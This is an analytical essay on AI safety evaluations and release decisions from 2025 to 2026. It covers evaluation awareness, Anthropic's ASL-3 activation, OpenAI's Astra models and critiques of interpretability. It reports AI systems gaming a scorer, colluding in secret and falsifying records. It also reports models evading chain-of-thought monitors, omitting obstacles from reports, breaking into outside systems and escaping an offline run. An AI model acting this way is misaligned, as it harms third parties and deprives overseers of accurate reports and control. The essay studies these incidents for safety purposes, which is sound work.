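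OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, the fall was about 57%. The awareness visible in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better record, although awareness it didn't express might. OpenAI has warned that a model's reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in its chain of thought. It also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and says developers need other ways to audit alignment.

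In one test, Astra never attacked the off-limits systems that Sol often attacked. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the test was contrived and easy to recognise, and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. OpenAI later clarified that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Suspecting an impossible task is different from noticing that the off-limits systems were a trap, so the result is less doubtful than the critic implies. But OpenAI also says testers can treat such results much like those from a test the model saw in training, which would make this result weak evidence that Astra behaves well elsewhere.

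Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result less informative. The AI Security Institute gave Astra hard simulated cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was rightly sure that nothing was real, these results would be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But the Institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents, so a model's belief that it is in a test is a poor reason to dismiss what it does there.

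Apollo Research had three days to examine Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the time was short, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

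That may be slightly too strict. If Astra mentioned a test in half of the research runs too, and every falsification happened in the other half, the rate in that half would be about 0.34%, still roughly a hundred times lower than Sol's. So if recognition explains the gap, Astra must have recognised many tests without saying so. Anthropic designed its suppression experiment to investigate that possibility.

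## Release decisions that followed from test results, 2025 to 2026

An accurate test protects people only if someone acts on the result. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that interpretability researchers, with extreme luck, build alarms that catch a fraction of an AI's deceptive thoughts. They then ask, "When the alarm goes off, will everyone just stop?"

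When the danger is real, the value of a warning is the product of three numbers:

value = chance of detection × chance that someone acts × harm averted by acting

If a test detects the danger half the time and the developer acts on 40% of warnings, the developer averts the harm in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. A perfect test would raise that to 40%, but if the developer never acted on warnings, it would be zero however accurate the test was.

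The last number can be small, because a safeguard may stop only part of the harm. It can even be negative if developers respond by retraining the AI until it fools the detector. The word "everyone" in the question also matters. If five developers have each built the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping when warned, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

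Anthropic and OpenAI have made several decisions since 2025 that show how two leading developers respond to warnings from their own tests.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, all of which were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, each model had a safety level that set its protections against misuse and theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could give enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not shown that it was far enough below that threshold.

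Anthropic's system card describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided each group's average score by the control group's to calculate the model's "uplift".

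| Help available | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. But Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This decision was sensible, because the groups were small and the average scores had margins of 11 to 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8.

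Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and one above 80% as confirming it. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

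According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic added classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information, and it offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes theft harder because the weights are a very large file. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran its biology prompts.

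According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections before it tested the finished Opus 4, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. Tests of Sonnet 3.7 had already shown some uplift, which gave engineers time to build the safeguards. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic never had to choose between releasing Opus 4 without them and holding it back. The case is therefore weak evidence that a test would make a company withhold a model, though it is good evidence that a test can lead a company to add protections.

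### How "we cannot rule it out" works

A company that relies on capability tests has to decide what to do when they set a lower bound but no upper one. Let *T* be the level of ability that calls for safeguards, *L* the most that the model has demonstrated, and *U* the most that it could do, as far as testers can establish. The company can adopt either of two rules:

- act if L ≥ T
- act unless U < T

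Under the first rule, a model gets no extra safeguards if testers fail to bring out its dangerous abilities. The second rule requires those safeguards unless testers show that the model lacks the abilities. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes the lack of an upper bound on the model's abilities a reason for caution. Anthropic followed the second rule when it gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections.

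Anthropic was more careful about the threshold it could not rule out, but it still needed an upper bound on Opus 4's capabilities because it also claimed to have ruled out ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It relied partly on Opus 4's failure to complete harder biology tasks consistently, despite extensive elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that such a failure is not strong evidence on its own.

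A slight doubt can justify adding safeguards even if it doesn't justify withholding a model. The earlier example assigned a value of 1 to releasing a safe model and −10 to releasing a dangerous one. If safeguards lower the value of a release by 0.1 and prevent 80% of the loss from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 1.25%. That is far below the roughly 9% that would justify withholding a model without safeguards.

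This reasoning works less well for extinction. If a dangerous model is worth −1,000, the same safeguards still leave a loss of 200. If the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.45%, releasing it with the safeguards is worse than withholding it. A pessimist can therefore agree that the safeguards are useful and still object to the release.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The company's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but would treat it as High.

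In the tests, the agent was close to expert level in some areas and unreliable in others. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates but below the experts' combined answers.

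Outside testers at SecureBio, which works on biological risks, gave the agent ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven other specialists thought the agent could do days of research in minutes, but they found mistakes that might delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

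OpenAI based its decision on the trend across several models. Its earlier models had already been on the verge of a High rating, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could bring a model to that rating even if none looked important alone. Looking at the trend is a good way to avoid the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before. OpenAI also called its results a lower bound.

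OpenAI went ahead with the launch, with the safeguards it requires for a High rating. It took the same precaution with its next main model, again without definitive evidence of the danger, according to its *GPT-5* system card.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, presented OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers to follow. A less favourable commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place, and added that any claim that it had would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Outsiders could see that the warning had changed the model's rating, but they could not fully check the new rating's effect on OpenAI's security.

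### GPT-6 Astra

The warning about GPT-6 Astra was stronger, because OpenAI found evidence that the model had crossed its highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

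Further tests established a minimum level for Astra's ability to attack software, which had been in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws to take full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary account.

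On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and in jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Attackers who can keep trying may still get past the model's own refusals. Classifiers provide another layer of protection, and some of them read the model's internal activity, so the safeguards included an interpretability method.

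OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned wider access for people defending computer systems. The company also added monitoring for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says this monitoring covered all customer use in which the model operates tools, at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI expected the checks to interrupt some legitimate customer work.

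Most customers still got the model quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that selected organisations would have access first, and that ordinary paying users and software developers would follow within days. The rollout began 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning. OpenAI had also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, before it announced the Critical rating.

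A LessWrong commentary on OpenAI's system card for Astra estimated that the company could do most of the training for the next version, GPT-6.1, in about a week. If so, it argued, pausing training for a few weeks would do little to slow overall progress. The delay could still have been worthwhile, since OpenAI used the time to build safeguards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Later that month OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse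 than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name publicly.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the failure. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. But a model that persists is also more likely to carry on without permission or use outside tools when that is unsafe.

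Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. The alarm was about deception, and OpenAI stopped the release. Stopping cost the company fairly little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The stop did not cover the whole product family. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported tests of a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

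OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of GPT-6.1's cancellation. Simply training the model to pass the failed tests might have removed the reported problems without improving its behaviour, but some problems were still visible. OpenAI admits in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. This resembles GPT-6.1's failure to tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI has not shown that GPT-6.2 is as bad as GPT-6.1 in this respect, but it released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in an area that had contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation.

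Other results make the favorable ones harder to trust. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI reported similar scores for the two generations on most alignment tests, which thezvi regards as a loss of ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His view is plausible here, though OpenAI would have had more to gain by leaving out the unflattering findings.

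OpenAI responded to some of the test results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says the company adjusted what the models refuse after they proved easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. It also tightened the default cyber restrictions so much that both models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The company was still investigating why the models omitted obstacles from their reports.

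A restricted cyber ability spread to an everyday model within eleven weeks. On recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol, which OpenAI intends for everyday work and offered to ChatGPT's paying users at launch, had therefore overtaken a model whose cyber abilities OpenAI had called Critical. Protection now depended almost entirely on safeguards, because the ability was no longer confined to one flagship model. However, in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

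### Stops after tests and stops after accidents

OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026 because something had already gone wrong. These stops provide less evidence about the value of tests, so they should be counted separately.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, for two weeks | Its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
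| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | The break-in and Astra's cyber tests | One large run restarted on 28 August |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent's escape from its restrictions on 20 September | Training resumed by mid-November without internet access |

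The effects of the break-in and of Astra's test results are hard to separate. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training for two weeks after the break-in. But its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the test results as reasons for its broader work on safeguards. The test results may well have made the company more cautious, but these accounts don't show whether it would have paused training because of the results alone.

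The September stop followed an accident. A model in training was supposed to be offline, but it contacted a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitor worked as intended, but the response was slow. Detection and action therefore need separate terms in the formula, since a more dangerous system could do a lot of harm in two hours.

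Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. That directly fixed the weakness the accident had exposed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also built a test based on what went wrong, and used it on Astra.

Test results alone led to more safeguards and a cancelled release, but every halt in training was at least partly a response to an accident. One likely reason is that an accident leaves much less room than a test result for argument about what would happen outside the laboratory. But an accident gives warning only after some of the harm has occurred. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure of a superhuman system to kill everyone, so they have no reason to be reassured by a company that stops after accidents.

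### Who decides

In each case, the developer judged the evidence about its own product. According to Anthropic, one internal team tested Opus 4, another criticised that team's report, and outside experts gave advice, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. OpenAI included evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in Astra's system card, but OpenAI itself concluded that the safeguards were good enough. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as Opus 4 came out, stressed that safety plans like Anthropic's were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced systems.

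This leaves companies a lot of discretion, even when they publish numerical thresholds. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although it scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores were too high to rule out danger, which required a score below 50%, but short of the 80% that would have confirmed it. Sonnet 4 would also have reached an uplift of 2.8 in the weapons-planning trial if the control group had averaged 15%, which was within the stated margin. Anthropic had good evidence for its decision, including Deloitte's finding that the model was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. But a stricter reader of the same rule could have said that Anthropic had not ruled out the danger.

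Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the experts' average score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images. Every model the company compared had passed it, including Sonnet 3.7, which ran at ASL-2. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between models. That may be the right scientific judgment, but a company that wanted to ignore a warning would say the same thing. Outsiders need to know before the score comes in how a developer will handle such a result.

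These cases also cannot show how often developers act on warnings. They are well known because the companies acted and announced it. A warning that a company ignored might never become public, so an estimate based on famous decisions would be too high. A fair estimate would require a list of every serious warning inside each company and what its managers did next.

A change in Anthropic's policy is the strongest evidence against relying on developers. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made the Opus 4 decision under the older, stricter policy, so that decision is a poor guide to what the company would do now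 if a test revealed a danger its safeguards could not handle.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause may leave the world no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one catches up. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would pause at any given time, and none would during a close race. Whether a company acted on a warning would then depend on its rivals' progress as well as on how serious the danger was.

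OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra amid intense competition. Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies had said it would make sense to pace development. Better tests could strengthen the case for doing so, but they cannot remove the incentive to keep going. In the example of the five developers, each has an 80% chance of stopping, so the chance that all five stop is about 33%. Even a perfect test would not raise it, because all five have already received the warning. If an enforceable agreement raised each developer's chance of stopping to 95%, the chance that all five stop would rise to about 77%.

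## The charge that evaluations and interpretability do harm

Some critics think safety research that can't certify a system is worse than worthless, because it can leave people worse off than if nobody had done it. Officials may mistake partial progress for a solution, or companies may use safety researchers' discoveries to build more powerful AI sooner. The accidents of 2026 added the worry that a dangerous-capability evaluation can cause the kind of damage testers hope to prevent. Each of these has happened at least once, but it is much harder to show that the damage outweighs the good the same work has done.

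### False assurance

Andreessen Horowitz responded to calls for AI safety guidelines by telling the US and UK governments that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The firm added that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", in a passage that the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces. Anyone who believed this had less reason to restrict models that the public can download and alter. Yann LeCun, the head of Meta's AI research, signed the statement, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others.

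Neel Nanda, who works in the field said to have achieved this, replied that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". He didn't think anyone could have come to believe it through a reasonable misreading of the research.

Like Casado, the partner who admitted that the claim was untrue, fellow supporter Carmack backed away from it. He called it "clearly incorrect", though he said he hadn't proofread the statement and didn't care much about that issue. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct the record. The admissions show that the claim was false, but not that any official relied on it. To count the episode as a serious harm, a critic would have to find a rule that one of the governments dropped or weakened because of the claim.

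Andreessen Horowitz had treated useful research as if it were sufficient, which is the reverse of treating insufficient research as worthless. In *EIS XIII* (2024), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, partly blamed Anthropic for the firm's claim, which seemed to him to have resulted from the way the company and its staff promoted their interpretability research. He objected to the lack of peer review and to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did.

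Casper's disappointment with Anthropic's latest paper rested partly on a forecast. About two weeks before it appeared, he had listed ten things it might do and given each a probability *p*. He scored the paper 1 − *p* for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't do. It did three of the ten and scored −0.74. This score is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected about 3.74 successes. The shortfall is small and could easily be chance. His better argument was that Anthropic hadn't shown that its method could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could.

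One commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, so the error was the investors' own. In another comment on *EIS XIII*, Nanda concluded that the firm was lying to governments rather than misled by Anthropic's publicity. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought that when a government gets the idea that interpretability is solved, people have to ask where the idea came from. He suggested that researchers write defensively, so that others can't easily misuse their claims, but admitted that this might be more trouble than it was worth.

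Casper's charge of harm applies only to the publicity, not to the research itself. He did not call the research worthless either. He thought sparse autoencoders might help people find useful clues, and had earlier named six possible uses for them. His complaint that nobody had shown them to be competitive is a judgment of marginal value, like Segerie's.

Some people charge more broadly that safety research lends legitimacy to a dangerous race. If the research persuades officials, recruits and investors that a company is responsible, it may help the company avoid regulation and raise money for more powerful models. Casper came close to this charge when he wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to score points "in social media, news, and government". The argument applies even to good research, which would lend a company more credibility than bad research. A method could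 therefore be useful to engineers and still do harm overall.

But this argument requires showing that officials or investors would have acted differently without the research, and that the difference did more harm than the research did good. Casper didn't try to show either. Some evidence also counts against him. Amodei, who runs the company Casper was criticising, has cited the immaturity of interpretability as a reason for export controls, which would give it more time to develop. And people could contradict Andreessen Horowitz with authority because interpretability researchers knew how little they had achieved. Without those researchers, the firm might have cited some other advance, and fewer experts could have corrected it.

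### Faster AI progress

Successful interpretability research could also do harm, because engineers who understand why a model works may find it easier to build a better one. Soares (2023) raised this worry in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, while repeating that he supported the research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to discoveries that would make AI much more capable, and he thought secrecy would slow the growth it needed. But he predicted that if the research ever became good enough to matter strategically, researchers would stumble on serious improvements in capability before their work could save anyone. He thought they would have to start keeping results private before that point.

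Soares proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. He wanted campaigns for secrecy to target research aimed directly at capabilities first, long before interpretability. He therefore judged that publishing interpretability research would probably become harmful later, not that the research was harmful in 2023.

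McKernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, developed the worry for Convergence Analysis, a research group, using ideas from his colleague Justin Shovelain. One of his examples, DeepMind's Chinchilla project, is weak evidence about research that reads a model's internals. The project worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, and DeepMind used the answer to train a model that beat its competitors. But DeepMind got this result by comparing the performance of many trained models.

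His other example is much better. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had reported that Anthropic's work on induction heads, the pattern-continuing components that Nanda had cited, was a core motivation for two papers on making models more capable. They said the researchers who wrote the papers had confirmed this.

McKernon advised researchers to choose safer topics within the field. He thought studying an AI's values was safer than studying how it plans, because engineers could use a better understanding of its planning to improve it. He also thought tools for people were much safer than tools that an AI could use on itself. GPT-4 had already written explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A model that could explain its own neurons and write good code might improve itself very quickly. But McKernon conceded that if cautious researchers left the field, commercial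 ones might carry on with less care.

One commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability research to the open-source software that AI programmers use, which gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter thought the case for secrecy wrongly assumed that interpretability advances through a few big insights, which a small group could keep private with little loss. Public interpretability tools would probably make AI more capable too, but the commenter preferred a world in which AI was six months further ahead and everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily.

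Whether this is a good trade depends on how much six more months of preparation would help. Suppose each extra month raises the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point. The tools would then have to raise that chance by more than three points to make up for the lost time. Someone who expects nobody to use the time well, as Yudkowsky mostly did in 2021, should value those months less and be more willing to publish.

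Only a few cases of spillover are known. Potts's history adds one, the image classifier redesigned in 2013. Segerie later largely abandoned his claim that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. The size of the field also makes a large effect less likely. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable. If interpretability had sped up that work by 1%, the average interpretability researcher would have contributed ten times as much to capabilities as someone who worked on them full time. Useful hints probably couldn't add up to that much, though one brilliant discovery could.

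This doesn't refute Soares, because he expected the dangerous discoveries to come late. There are also reasons to think spillover will grow. Another commenter on his post recalled a suggestion that as models become more expensive, engineers can afford less trial and error and may turn to interpretability for ideas. McKernon's worry about AI systems studying themselves is less remote than it was in 2023, now that METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to the company's own AI.

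Interpretability might also speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Amodei has pointed out that the opacity of AI models is a legal barrier to using them for some purposes. If companies could explain their models' decisions, they could sell them for those uses and spend the revenue on more powerful models. Counting the papers that cite interpretability research would not measure this effect.

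### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised large joint projects to fool the program that scored the test.

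About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it lay outside their task. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. They had already found a simpler way to cheat, but expected the program to read the record of their work and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the simpler way would have worked.

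Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The attack also compromised login credentials on four other platforms. At least a week passed after the first signs of trouble before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", because there was so much material. The agents under investigation had also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

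### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. It announced three incidents a week later and a fourth in September. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

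Anthropic's later assessment describes what the models did in each case. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

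The first three incidents came from six test runs. Anthropic found them by scanning about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, so roughly one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. If every run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 35% in 10,000 runs and almost 99% in 100,000. These figures are only a rough guide because some runs were riskier than others, but a developer that tests on this scale can't rely on accidents being rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour. They reward models for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them without the safeguards that protect customers' versions.

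### What the companies learned

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew this, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. This was a small case of false assurance, which Anthropic gave after relying on a behavioural method that was insufficient for the question.

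The company changed its mind after combining several methods. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the attack and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Interpretability contributed only weak evidence that the model's statements may sometimes have been more confident than its internal state. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

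Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a cyber task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since built one. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% figure may not carry over to real systems.

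The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One set of monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat nothing as real. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic resumed its own cyber evaluations fairly soon, after moving the riskiest ones to better-isolated systems and adding a monitor that stops a run if a model tries to escape. It kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold for longer, but had resumed them by 31 August. It now asks every outside tester who works with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. Testers have to keep the environment offline by default, check that it is sealed before each evaluation and watch the model continuously. They should also confirm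 that each task has a solution, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did. And they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, because that false statement may have helped convince Claude that real systems were part of the exercise.

The company had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and some remained paused when the external evaluations restarted.

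### What would show net harm

Deciding whether testing did more harm than good requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the tests. The damage to Hugging Face and the other victims counts against testing. The harm that developers prevented by acting on test results, including any prevented by the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, counts in its favour. Accidents that would have happened anyway should be left out of the comparison.

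That last category is hard to estimate. OpenAI's escape in September happened during training, so agents can break their restrictions outside evaluations. But Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The versions customers use would therefore probably not have done the same damage, and the decision to test without safeguards was part of the cause.

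METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, and Anthropic investigated why its models had behaved as they did. Neither question requires anyone to weigh the damage from testing against the damage that testing prevents. Such a comparison could start from a simple rule. Let *s* be the chance that a test leads a developer to prevent a harm of size *D*, and let *q* be the extra chance that running the test causes a harm of size *H*. The test is worth running, apart from its other costs, if:

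s × D > q × H

Developers can do a lot to reduce *q* for the models of 2026. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and sealed tests would still have measured the models' cyber skills. These accidents therefore support secure testing much more than they support giving up tests.

Better security may not be enough for stronger models. OpenAI's test environment was sealed, and its agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. If a superhuman system could escape from any environment, an escape during a test might be as catastrophic as one after release. *H* would then equal *D*, and the test would be worth running only if it was more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to cause it. A pessimist could reasonably refuse to run it. But the same system could escape during training or ordinary use, so this is an objection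 to building the system at all.
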